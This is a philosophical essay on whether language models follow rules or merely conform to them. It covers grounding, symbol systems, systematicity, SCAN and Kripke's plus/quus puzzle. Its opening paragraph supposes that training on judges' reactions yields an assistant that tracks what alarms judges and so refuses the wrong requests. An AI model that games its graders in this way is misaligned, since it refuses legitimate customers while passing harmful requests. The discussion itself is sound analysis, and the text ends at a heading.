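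The judges, however, reward what they believe is harmless. If they are consistently alarmed by replica swords but not by a dangerous recipe in bland chemical language, training will favour states that track what alarms judges. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien" and not match human concepts. An assistant with a state grounded in what alarms judges would refuse the wrong requests, which would be worse for the shop than an ungrounded assistant that sorted the requests correctly.

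They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in Othello. It developed internal states that encoded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When researchers changed one of these states so that the model treated an opponent's piece as the current player's, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Pretraining selected for tracking the board because it was an efficient way to predict moves. But Othello has a fixed board and exact rules, and no comparable rules settle what counts as a weapon. They expect this route to work only in limited domains.

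### A grounded model and its lucky double

Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and that language models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if it determined whether a model's states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate, since simple animals have internal states with meaning and a complex system might produce impressive text without having such states.

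They accept a surprising consequence of this separation. If an untrained model began, by chance, with exactly the same parameters as a fully trained one, they say the untrained model wouldn't be grounded, since nothing would have selected its states for carrying information. But the two models would process the letter about the broom handle identically and be equally likely to refuse.

So if their theory is right, a lack of grounding needn't show in any part of applying the policy. However, the untrained double has no standard of its own for what counts as a mistake. If it classified a teaspoon as a weapon, nothing in its history would make this an error, although the shop's owner could still call it one. Another difference is that the trained model gets the letter right partly because its training rewarded tracking the relevant facts, while the double gets it right by luck.

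Their theory also implies that cameras and robot bodies aren't enough for grounding. In SayCan, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements didn't help ground the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success. A camera might therefore help the shop's assistant spot a spear on the counter without grounding the word "spear".

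Two readers of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary on the Brains Blog thought that the theory's requirements for grounding were too weak. One objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The other, Wojciech Kryszak, observed that people also select the internal states of ordinary automatic controllers because those states guide successful behaviour. The thermometer isn't a good counterexample, because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that grounded models understand anything. Kryszak's example is better. If a heating controller can have referential grounding, then such grounding is a modest achievement, and we should be careful about treating it as what separates following a rule from merely conforming to one.

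### Inheriting a word from other people

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also argues that the words in a model's output can refer to things, but he relies on how people pass words on to one another. He starts from Saul Kripke's work on names. In one example, Martha has been living with an isolated community and first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he wasn't born in the United States. If she repeats this to someone else, she is talking about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. So a speaker can refer to someone without knowing any description that picks him out.

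Kripke argues that a name refers through a chain of communication, which starts when somebody names a person or thing and continues as others learn the name from earlier speakers. When Martha says "Obama", she refers to him because the chain through which she learned the name leads back to him. Koch argues that training can make a language model another link in such chains, since the people who wrote its training text were already links.

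Kripke added that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and so can't intend anything, which means they can't meet this requirement as stated. But he distinguishes it from a weaker version, which asks only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently, and a model without intentions meets that one. Koch concludes that models can refer with proper names and with a much wider class of terms.

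He therefore rejects the octopus as a test of reference. The octopus couldn't tell a coconut from a rock, but people can refer to things they couldn't identify. Martha, for example, can refer to Obama even though she couldn't pick him out of a crowd.

This is also why reference alone is of limited use in applying a rule. If the shop told Martha to refuse entry to Barack Obama, she would know who the rule was about and could ask other people what he looked like. Without their help, she would probably let him in. Similarly, if a model can inherit the reference of "weapon", the shop's policy is about weapons when the model applies it. But the model still has to tell which things are weapons, which can be difficult even for people who have handled many of them. So Koch has an answer to the charge that the assistant's refusals aren't about anything, but his argument gives us no more reason to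 expect them to be correct.

### Solving the problem or getting round it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that training text comes from people whose words are grounded, but deny that the model acquires this grounding. They argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by relying on the grounding work people have already done.

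One account compares how a person and a model arrive at claims about the world. For someone with a question in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and let P_AI(h) be the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that reliable texts support every proposition the reader takes from it. People can also learn about the world directly through experience, which the model cannot do. The model even depends on a human reader to interpret its words as propositions.

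In one of Floridi and colleagues' examples, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund rule for bereaved passengers that wasn't in the airline's policy. The answer was unsound whether the chatbot gave the invented rule instead of the real one or alongside it. They regard such failures as inevitable because an ungrounded model can't distinguish what is true from what is statistically plausible. When a sentence puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, for instance, the model has no independent access to Paris to check it against.

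That may explain some errors about the Eiffel Tower, but it explains the Air Canada case poorly. The chatbot was wrong about what a document said, and it could have avoided the mistake by keeping to the text, without any experience of flying or bereavement. Their definition of soundness also compares claims drawn from one text with claims drawn from another, so a system with no grounding could satisfy it. If the shop's assistant invented an exception to the weapons rule, it would have failed to use the policy's stated content, and we couldn't infer that "weapon" was ungrounded.

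For unfamiliar cases, their account predicts more specifically that borrowing from human text will work where the texts are accurate and plentiful, and fail, sometimes gradually, where they are not. The assistant should therefore deal well with spears and less well with a device that nobody has described.

Floridi and colleagues also reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some of a model's internal states track features of the world, this tracking is parasitic on the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this dependence, because they distinguish how a state gets its meaning from whether it has any. Harnad's dictionary example shows that somebody has to connect some words with the world, because words can't get all their meaning from other words. But it doesn't show that each user of a language has to do this personally, and on Kripke's account of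 names, they don't have to.

Harnad does require it of each user, but he would accept a robot that learned to recognise and handle things as well as people do over a lifetime. Floridi and colleagues are stricter, because they classify camera images and robot sensor readings as further representations and say that grounding requires experience of the world itself. But human eyes also send signals to a brain, and it isn't clear why those signals count as access to the world when a robot's don't.

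Harnad agrees with them that language models lack grounding, but thinks their account of human experience leaves out too much. It represents experience as a relation between people and the world, whereas he thinks grounding requires people to do things with what their words refer to, not just receive input from those things and name them. He also objects to the word "circumvent", since in his view the models are cheating. Turing proposed testing whether a machine could converse like a person, but didn't explicitly consider a machine that could draw on nearly everything people have written. Harnad compares that text to crib notes. He doesn't think people who learn from definitions are cheating, because they build on words they have grounded for themselves.

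The charge of cheating is serious if the aim, like Harnad's, is to explain how people understand language. The shop only wants the assistant to refuse to help with the broom handle, and good crib notes can be enough for that. They are less useful if a customer describes an unfamiliar device by its parts without saying what it is for. The assistant then has to work out what would happen if somebody used it. A person might learn to do this by handling similar objects, but a model might also learn it from enough writing about levers, springs and blades. The plausible answers about coconut catapults suggest that this sometimes happens.

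## The case that formal manipulation is enough

Harnad wants to explain how people mean what they say, and he thinks this takes more than handling symbols correctly. Defenders of the computational view start instead by asking how anything made of matter can reason and follow rules, and they think the correct handling of symbols answers most of that question.

### Computing by rule

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing asked what such a person can do by following fixed instructions. He pictured her working on squared paper, which he simplified to a strip one square wide. She can take in only a few squares at once, so she has to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 figure by figure to tell whether they are the same number. Turing also assumed that she has finitely many symbols and finitely many "states of mind", because with infinitely many she would confuse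 some of them. At each step she changes a symbol in view or looks at a nearby square, and her state of mind may change too. What she sees and her state of mind determine the step. A machine with one internal configuration for each state of mind can therefore do the same work.

Turing also gave a version that replaces states of mind with something more definite. Suppose the human computer is so easily distracted that she does only one step at a sitting, then leaves a note with enough instructions for her to take the next step and write the next note. The note consists of more symbols, and it replaces whatever her state of mind contributed to the calculation. She still has to understand the note, but a machine can take steps this small without anyone reading anything. The analysis shows that a calculation can go right even if nothing in the process grasps what the numbers are about, but it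 doesn't explain what it is for the person to understand her note.

In 1976, Newell and Simon turned this kind of analysis into a hypothesis about intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as one that contains physical patterns called symbols, expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and accepted that evidence could refute it.

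Newell and Simon did not think that manipulating meaningless shapes was enough. In their history of the subject, logicians made progress by setting meaning aside, and computer scientists restored some of it in 1956, when they began to write programs whose symbols designated things. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. If the word "refuse" triggers the shop's refusal routine, the assistant interprets the word, with no separate act of understanding required.

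This account is useful for explaining how a machine can act on an instruction, but designation can require very little. In the programs Newell and Simon had in mind, a symbol often designated another structure in the computer's memory. An assistant that uses the word "weapon" to look up a list of banned items has access to the list but not to spears. Their definition also allows links to outside objects, which a robot could have. So even this classic statement of the computational view includes some connection between symbols and objects, although a much weaker one than Harnad requires.

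### How shape can preserve truth

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explained why a machine that responds only to shapes can be useful. He described a formal system as a game with tokens, a starting position and permitted moves. The tokens can be made of anything. You could play peg solitaire with helicopters on a big enough board, or with two baskets, 33 labelled dominoes and a rule about moving dominoes in threes. Hardly anyone would recognise the domino version until somebody laid the dominoes out in the pattern of the board.

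The tokens of some systems also have an interpretation, so that they make claims about the world. Haugeland calls the rules of such a system truth-preserving if, starting from true tokens, the permitted moves add only true ones. A short derivation shows how this can happen. Commands are neither true nor false, so the letters here stand for statements about what the shop's policy requires:

1. L → F (if the request is late, the policy requires a refusal)
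2. F → N (if the policy requires a refusal, the clerk must send a letter)
3. L (the request is late)

The game's one rule is that if one line has the form A → B and another line is exactly A, you may write B. You only have to match shapes to get F on line 4 from lines 1 and 3, and then N on line 5 from lines 2 and 4.

Line 5 must nevertheless be true if the first three lines are. Logicians define A → B as false only when A is true and B is false. So if A → B and A are both true, B must be true as well. This holds whatever the letters stand for.

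A rule can be formal and still lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, a rule that lets you write A whenever you have A → B and B is as easy to apply by shape as a valid one. Suppose a shop refuses refunds on both late returns and damaged goods. If a customer returns damaged goods on time and is refused a refund, the rule would let you conclude that the return was late. Logicians need the meanings only when they choose the rules, and after that a machine can apply the rules without them. Haugeland's slogan that the semantics will take care of itself therefore depends on a person or process having chosen the rules well. In a language model, training has to select the rules, and the training text contains many bad arguments as well as good ones.

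Haugeland also thought logic and mathematics were a special case, because their rules only have to preserve truth. In conversation, a true remark can still be irrelevant, rude or too obvious to mention. A system that converses has to preserve good sense as well, and Haugeland knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is.

The computational view attracted Haugeland because it dealt with an old puzzle about rules. Applying a rule of reasoning to a thought seems to require someone who understands both the thought and the rule. If that someone is a little person in the head, we have to explain how the little person thinks. A chess program needs no little person, yet Haugeland says it follows rules in at least two senses. It keeps to the laws of chess, and it uses rules of thumb, such as not trading a queen for a pawn, to choose among the 30 or so legal moves. Its play depends on the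 rule about queens, just as what a keypress does depends on whether the machine is running vi or emacs. This dependence counts against the reply Searle would give, that the program only behaves as if it followed the rules.

### Meaning as a role in inference

So far, the symbols have meaning because people interpret them. Inferential role semantics would remove the need for an interpreter by identifying a word's meaning with its role in inference. The theory is most convincing for logical words such as "and", where even Coelho Mollo and Millière think it may be right. "Refund" has a more complicated role. If Ann got a refund for a kettle, she had paid for it, she has her money back, and she probably no longer has the kettle. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) groups this theory with others that take phrases to refer to "the world as conceptualized by language users",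 not to the world itself.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied a theory of this kind to language models. Their example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things a word refers to can't determine its meaning. On their account, a stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The word's meaning comes from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when the meanings of those words change. For example, once credit cards existed, everyone could see that you might buy stamps with one.

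Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. In the same way, a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, and another in which a few examples connected to the world were enough to line up a model's concepts with the real ones. If so, a learner may be able to learn much of what "red" means before seeing anything red.

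Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. On their view, the octopus on the telegraph cable lacks part of the role of "coconut", just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the role of "water", though both used the word meaningfully. They also say that we can't tell which meanings a model has from its architecture or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

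The postage stamp example shows that we don't learn a word by being shown everything it applies to, but it doesn't show that we can do without reference. When we decide that a scent could be a stamp, we rely on knowing what letters and payments are, and a critic will ask how the words "letter" and "payment" got their meaning.

### Swapping what the words refer to

A well-known weakness of roles is that very different interpretations can fit the same pattern of inferences. Haugeland seemed to find the opposite when he imagined a machine that prints strings such as "= 5 = 1 ÷", using fifteen symbols from ordinary arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen usual meanings among the symbols. Under one, this string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, and the machine's other strings are false as well. Under another, it means 1 + 1 = 2, and the other strings also come out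 true. Haugeland thought an interpretation this rare must reflect a real relation between the symbols and numbers.

But he only shuffled ordinary meanings. Alternatives are easy to construct if we also allow odd ones. Suppose the shop has two customers, Ann and Bob, and only Ann is late. Let "Ann" now refer to Bob and "Bob" to Ann, and let "late" apply to a customer exactly when the other customer is late. "Ann is late" is still true, because it now means that the customer other than Bob is late. "Bob is late" is still false. In general, let π be any rearrangement of the things under discussion. If each name a now refers to π(a), and each predicate P now applies to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x, then P(a) keeps its truth value. The same method works for relations such as "owes", so every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference stays valid. Hilary Putnam used arguments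 like this to show that even a complete set of true sentences wouldn't determine what its words refer to.

So if meaning includes reference, inferential role doesn't fix meaning. A defender can answer that following a rule may not require fixed reference. The standard example is chess, which The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* describes as a formal system whose tokens have no meaning outside the rules of the game. Someone who moves her bishops only along diagonals because of the rule is following it, and it would be odd to object that "bishop" doesn't refer to anything beyond the board.

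The refund policy is different because somebody gets the money. Haugeland thought that when a system acts, a good interpretation must make its decisions match what it does. If the assistant's output "pay Ann" puts money into Ann's account, we can hardly read it as a decision to pay Bob. A sceptic can still reinterpret "pay" as "pay the other customer" to make the swapped reading fit again. This doesn't matter to the shop, since the right customer gets the money on either reading. But the shop does need the word to be connected to the account, and inferences among words can't supply that connection. Inferential role may be all an assistant needs to work out what a policy requires, but it also needs a reliable link to the world to carry out the decision.

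### The argument from systematicity

A word can have a stable inferential role only if it makes much the same contribution to many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that this requires symbols with parts. They were attacking connectionism, the attempt to model thought with networks of simple connected units. Those networks are the ancestors of today's language models.

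They compare knowing English with having memorised an enormous phrase book. You can learn one entry in a phrase book without learning any of the others. You might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is like that. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".
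2. If each sentence were a single unstructured symbol, this would be a mystery. If both sentences consist of the same parts in different positions, it is what we should expect.
3. Thought is systematic in the same way. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.
4. So the mental representations behind these two thoughts also consist of the same parts, and each part means much the same in both.
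5. Connectionist networks have no such parts, unless someone uses them to build a symbol system.
6. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the way that a computer program is a pattern of voltages.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals without language were systematic too. Otherwise, there should be animals that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger than the square. They admitted this was an empirical question, but were prepared to bet that they were right.

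Fodor and Pylyshyn also admitted that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since you can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer", and that idioms are exceptions, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't tell you that "kick the bucket" means to die. But a reader can understand much of a phrase from its structure without knowing every word. They point out that you can know that a good flurg is one that satisfies whatever interest people take in flurgs, without knowing what a flurg is. The clerk with the "blick" button relies on the same ability.

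Systematicity matters for policies because a small change in word order can reverse who may do what. A system that can apply "managers may overrule clerks" should also be able to apply "clerks may overrule managers" if the shop changes its policy. An assistant that had learned a separate response for each familiar sentence could apply the first but fail on the second.

Step 5 is the most doubtful. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they have no alternative to the classical theory. To escape the dilemma, they need a network that has the benefits of structure without being a classical symbol system.

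### Structure without separate parts

Paul Smolensky began work on such a network as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a structure consists of roles, such as first word and second word, and the fillers that occupy them. Each role and each filler is a vector. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, defines the tensor product of two vectors, written f ⊗ r, as all the products of a number from f with a number from r. To represent a whole structure s, we add up the products for all its filler–role pairs:

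s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take the two-word phrase "house boat". Let "house" be (1, 2) and "boat" be (3, 1), and let the first position be (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Then "house" in first position gives the four numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, and "boat" in second position gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Their sum is 4, −2, 3, 1. The same words in the other order, "boat house", give 4, 2, 3, −1, so the two phrases have different representations.

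We can find the first word in "house boat" by multiplying each pair of numbers by (1, 1), adding the results, and dividing by 2. The pair 4, −2 gives 1, and the pair 3, 1 gives 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or "house". Doing the same with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), or "boat". Recovery is exact here because the role vectors for the two positions are at right angles. Smolensky shows that accurate recovery is possible under the weaker condition that no role vector is a combination of the others. If there are more roles than the network has room for, the words gradually start to interfere with each other.

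None of the four numbers belongs to "house" alone. The 4, for instance, is 1 from "house" plus 3 from "boat". Smolensky thought that much of the mind's processing works on whole patterns like this, many parts at a time, and that symbolic descriptions of it are only approximate. He made an exception for conscious rule-following. He thought a network could model it by retrieving a rule structured like a sentence and interpreting it.

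Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's tensor products did not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why any mind that can represent "John loves the girl" can also represent "the girl loves John". Smolensky had shown that a network can represent both, but a network that uses tensor products could also represent only the first.

But classical symbol systems have the same problem. A programmer can write a grammar that allows "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object. The program still has symbols with parts and rules that respond to those parts, but it accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Kenneth Aizawa concluded that neither side had explained systematicity. The classical theorist has to add the assumption that the grammar treats all nouns alike, and the connectionist can add a similar assumption about a network. His conclusion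 seems right, although symbols with parts make it easy to see what the extra assumption should be.

### From "jump" to invented languages

If neither architecture guarantees systematicity, we have to test which systems acquire it and from what training. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They created SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with actions. For example, "walk twice" requires the output WALK WALK. After training on a random sample of the commands, their best network got more than 99% of the rest right.

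In another test, the training included "jump" only on its own, but included the other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice" and "run and look left". The best network then scored about 1% on commands such as "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" in the same way, a network scored about 90%, probably because the corresponding action occurred in many other training examples.

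This was striking evidence that good performance on familiar patterns can hide a lack of systematicity, but it was less fair as a comparison with people. These networks started with no language, and their training gave them little reason to treat "jump" like "walk", whereas a person who meets a new verb has already seen thousands of other words used in new combinations.

Lake and Baroni gave a network something like that experience in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They first showed 25 people 14 examples of an invented language. "Dax" went with a red circle, "lug" with a blue one and "wif" with a green one. "Lug fep" went with three blue circles, and "lug kiki wif" with a green circle followed by a blue one. Nobody told the participants that "fep" means "three times" or that "kiki" reverses the order. "Zup" went with a yellow circle and,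 like "jump", appeared only by itself. The participants then had to produce the circles for new phrases, such as "zup fep", and got about 81% right.

The network practised on a long series of small invented languages. Words such as "dax" changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples each time and combine them. It scored about 82% on the language that people had seen, which was new to the network. This was close to people's score partly because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in its training. More importantly, an ordinary kind of network, with no built-in symbols or grammar, learned to use a new word in combinations it had never met. A network trained this way also passed the "jump" test almost perfectly, though it still failed when SCAN commands required longer outputs than those in training.

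Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that training had built a symbol system inside the network. That may be true, but we can't tell from the scores. And if they claimed that any successful network must contain a symbol system, that would no longer be an empirical claim about minds.

### What language models have added

SCAN soon stopped being difficult for language models. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99% right, even on commands longer than the examples. With an ordinary prompt to reason step by step, it got only 16% right. The test differed from the 2018 experiment because pretraining had already exposed the model to "jump" in many sentences. The result does show that the model could apply the same small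 rules repeatedly once the prompt had divided up the work.

Other experiments test for grammatical structure that word frequency can't explain. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, point out that the early model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. A fairer test compares sentences that differ in only one way, such as "are" versus "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and so favours "is", but GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in nearly all such cases. It had learned to connect the verb with its subject across the words in between. Futrell and Mahowald warn that models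 can also get the right answer through a shortcut that happens to work on the test sentences.

Invented words make some shortcuts harder to use. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and three other models on Turkish and Finnish, in which a single word can contain a long chain of endings. An English version of their first task would be to build "unhelpfulness" from "help", "-ness", "un-" and "-ful". In half the tests, the researchers replaced the root with an invented one and gave the original root as its definition. The models therefore had the same information about meaning in both versions, and only the form of the root was new.

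GPT-4 did best of the four models, but scored 43 percentage points below native speakers in Turkish with familiar roots and 51 points below with invented ones. The gaps in Finnish were 41 and 49 points. With invented roots, GPT-4's scores fell by about ten points and native speakers' by three or fewer. In a second task, the models judged whether words were well formed. They did much better than chance on single words, but often misjudged at least one of the words made from the same set of pieces. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a system that can judge one of these words correctly to be able to judge the others too.

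These figures describe models from 2024, compared with only two native speakers per language, and we can infer little from them about what current models can do. Language models also split words into tokens that needn't match grammatical endings, which may have made the task harder for reasons unrelated to rules. Still, those models had some ability to combine parts, though it depended on how familiar the parts looked. This partial ability is hard to fit into a debate that assumes a system either has symbols with parts or merely has habits.

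If a later model made no mistakes with new roots, new verbs or new invented languages, that would be good evidence that it follows the rules it has inferred, since no stored response to "zup fep" could explain its answers. It would not settle what the words refer to. In the 2023 experiment, people saw red circles, but the network only produced a symbol that the researchers read as "red". If the researchers had swapped the colors they assigned to the symbols for red and blue, in both the examples and the answers, the network would have done exactly as well.

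"Fep" is different because the network correctly produces the symbol three times however we rename the colours. In Newell and Simon's terms, "fep" designates a process the network can carry out. The computational view has its strongest claim to have explained both rule-following and meaning for words like this, which tell a system what to do with other symbols.

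## The case that rules live in practices

Lake and Baroni's participants saw "lug fep" paired with three blue circles, and usually took "fep" to mean "three times". But the examples also fitted "three times, except after 'zup'". Nobody would think of the second meaning, but philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein ask what makes it wrong, given that the examples don't rule it out.

Contact with the world doesn't obviously settle which rule a person is following. Suppose a child learns "green" as Harnad recommends, by handling grass, limes and frogs. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before the year 2100 and blue from then on. Everything the child has handled fits "grue" as well as "green". Philosophers who make this argument conclude that neither symbols nor grounding determines which rule someone is following, and many of them look instead at how people train and correct one another.

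### 68 + 57

Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Jones has answered 4 to 2 + 2 and 110 to 55 + 55. Plus and quus agree on these and every other sum she has done. When someone then asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should say 5 if she wants to keep using the word as before.

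The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that 68 quus 57 is 5, but asks which function Jones's word "plus" stood for. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus "absolutely wild", but it isn't logically impossible, so some fact about Jones ought to refute it. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought. Kripke argues that if she still can't find such a fact, there isn't one, and that if nothing made "plus" mean addition in the past, nothing does now.

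Her past answers can't be the fact, because they fit both functions. She might reply that she learned a general rule rather than a list of answers: to add x and y, count out x marbles, count out y more, and count the whole heap. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Perhaps Jones meant "quount", which is to count as usual unless one of the two heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule she states to explain "count" will contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret too.

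David Lewis thought the innocent answer was right. On his view, adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is doing something different, so addition is the more natural and therefore better candidate for what Jones means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's doubt that one notion of naturalness could cover both colours and mathematical functions. It also points out that Jones doesn't compare how natural the candidates are to work out what she means, but just seems to know.

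### What Jones would have said

The most popular answer is that Jones meant addition because she was disposed to give sums. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. Theories that locate meaning in inferential role or in causal links to the world usually rely on such dispositions, so both kinds of theory are at risk if this answer fails.

Kripke has three objections to the view that dispositions determine meaning. First, Jones's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, dispositions include mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, 28 correctly answers a different question, but we want to say she got the sum wrong. Third, what Jones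 means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she should say, and her dispositions determine only what she will say.

The best reply starts from how people add. For 68 + 57, Jones adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. Repeating such steps would yield an answer for numbers of any length. Simon Blackburn argued that this answer counts even for numbers Jones could never reach. He compared her to a glass that is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. To deal with mistakes, Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we count only what Jones does in normal conditions, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. He also required that her proportion of wrong answers shrink towards zero as she does more sums.

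Boghossian objected to the comparison with the glass. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri without first changing, but Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world champion. Against Warren, the encyclopedia argues that his normal conditions don't rule out that Jones means some quus-like function and consistently miscalculates it.

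That last objection assumes that what Jones means can differ from what she steadily does when nothing interferes, and Warren denies this. Smith is a harder case for him if she forgets to carry even when sober and rested. Warren could say that she would change her answer if someone pointed to the missing 1. This is plausible, but it brings in a second person, and it helps only if Smith is disposed to accept good corrections and reject bad ones, so we still need to know what makes a correction good.

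### The regress of interpretations

Müller took understanding a rule to mean giving it an interpretation. In sections 198 to 202 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein explains why understanding must involve more than that. His example is a signpost. We could read it as pointing from the tip of the arrow to the tail, so it seems to need an interpretation before it can guide anyone. But an interpretation is another sign, which we could also misread. The shop might add a note to its refund policy saying that the 30 days start at the purchase, and then a note on what counts as a purchase, but a perverse clerk could misread every note.

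If following a rule always required an interpretation, we could make any action accord or conflict with the rule, so there would be no such thing as getting it right. Wittgenstein concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that this grasp shows in what we do from case to case. He adds that people follow signposts only where there is a custom of using them, and that thinking you are following a rule is not the same as following it. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, stresses that Wittgenstein denies only that rules need an interpretation to determine what to do, not that they determine it.

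Logic has a similar regress. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895, has the Tortoise accept two claims from Euclid:

A. If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
B. Two sides of this triangle are each equal to the same third thing.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B, and Achilles wants it to accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise asks him to write down a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It accepts C but still not Z, because it hasn't yet accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D. Months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps. Adding a premise can't replace the act of drawing the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted on Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*,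 took this to show that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

Defenders of the computational view can accept this. The machine that derived a refusal from "L → F" and "L" wrote F without needing an extra line for that step. But Kripke considered machines too. If this one someday writes something other than F, the sceptic can ask whether it has broken down or is correctly applying a quus-like rule that it had all along. Kripke thought the answer depended on what the designer intended, much as Searle thought a computer's rules depended on an observer.

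### Pattern-governed behaviour

In 1954 Wilfrid Sellars discussed a regress in learning to speak. If a child learned a language by obeying rules for its words, she would need another language to understand the rules. Yet speaking a language can't be just happening to make the right noises. Sellars's middle way was "pattern-governed behaviour". Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 definition of this as behaviour that shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and weakened tendencies to depart from it. The learner doesn't have to intend the pattern.

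A child learns to say "red" when she sees something red, to go from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet", and to get off the tracks when someone shouts "Beware, cable car!" She doesn't know any rules for these moves, but the adults who train her do. Sellars distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to keep time, though it can't obey an instruction to do so. In the same way, a small child ought to call red things red, and the adults ought to teach her to. Later she learns the rules themselves and can correct herself and other people.

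The pattern helps to explain what the child does, unlike the behaviour of someone who conforms by luck, because her trainers reinforce responses that fit it. But they can reinforce her responses to only finitely many red things and sums, so reinforcement alone doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic.

### What could make 125 the right answer

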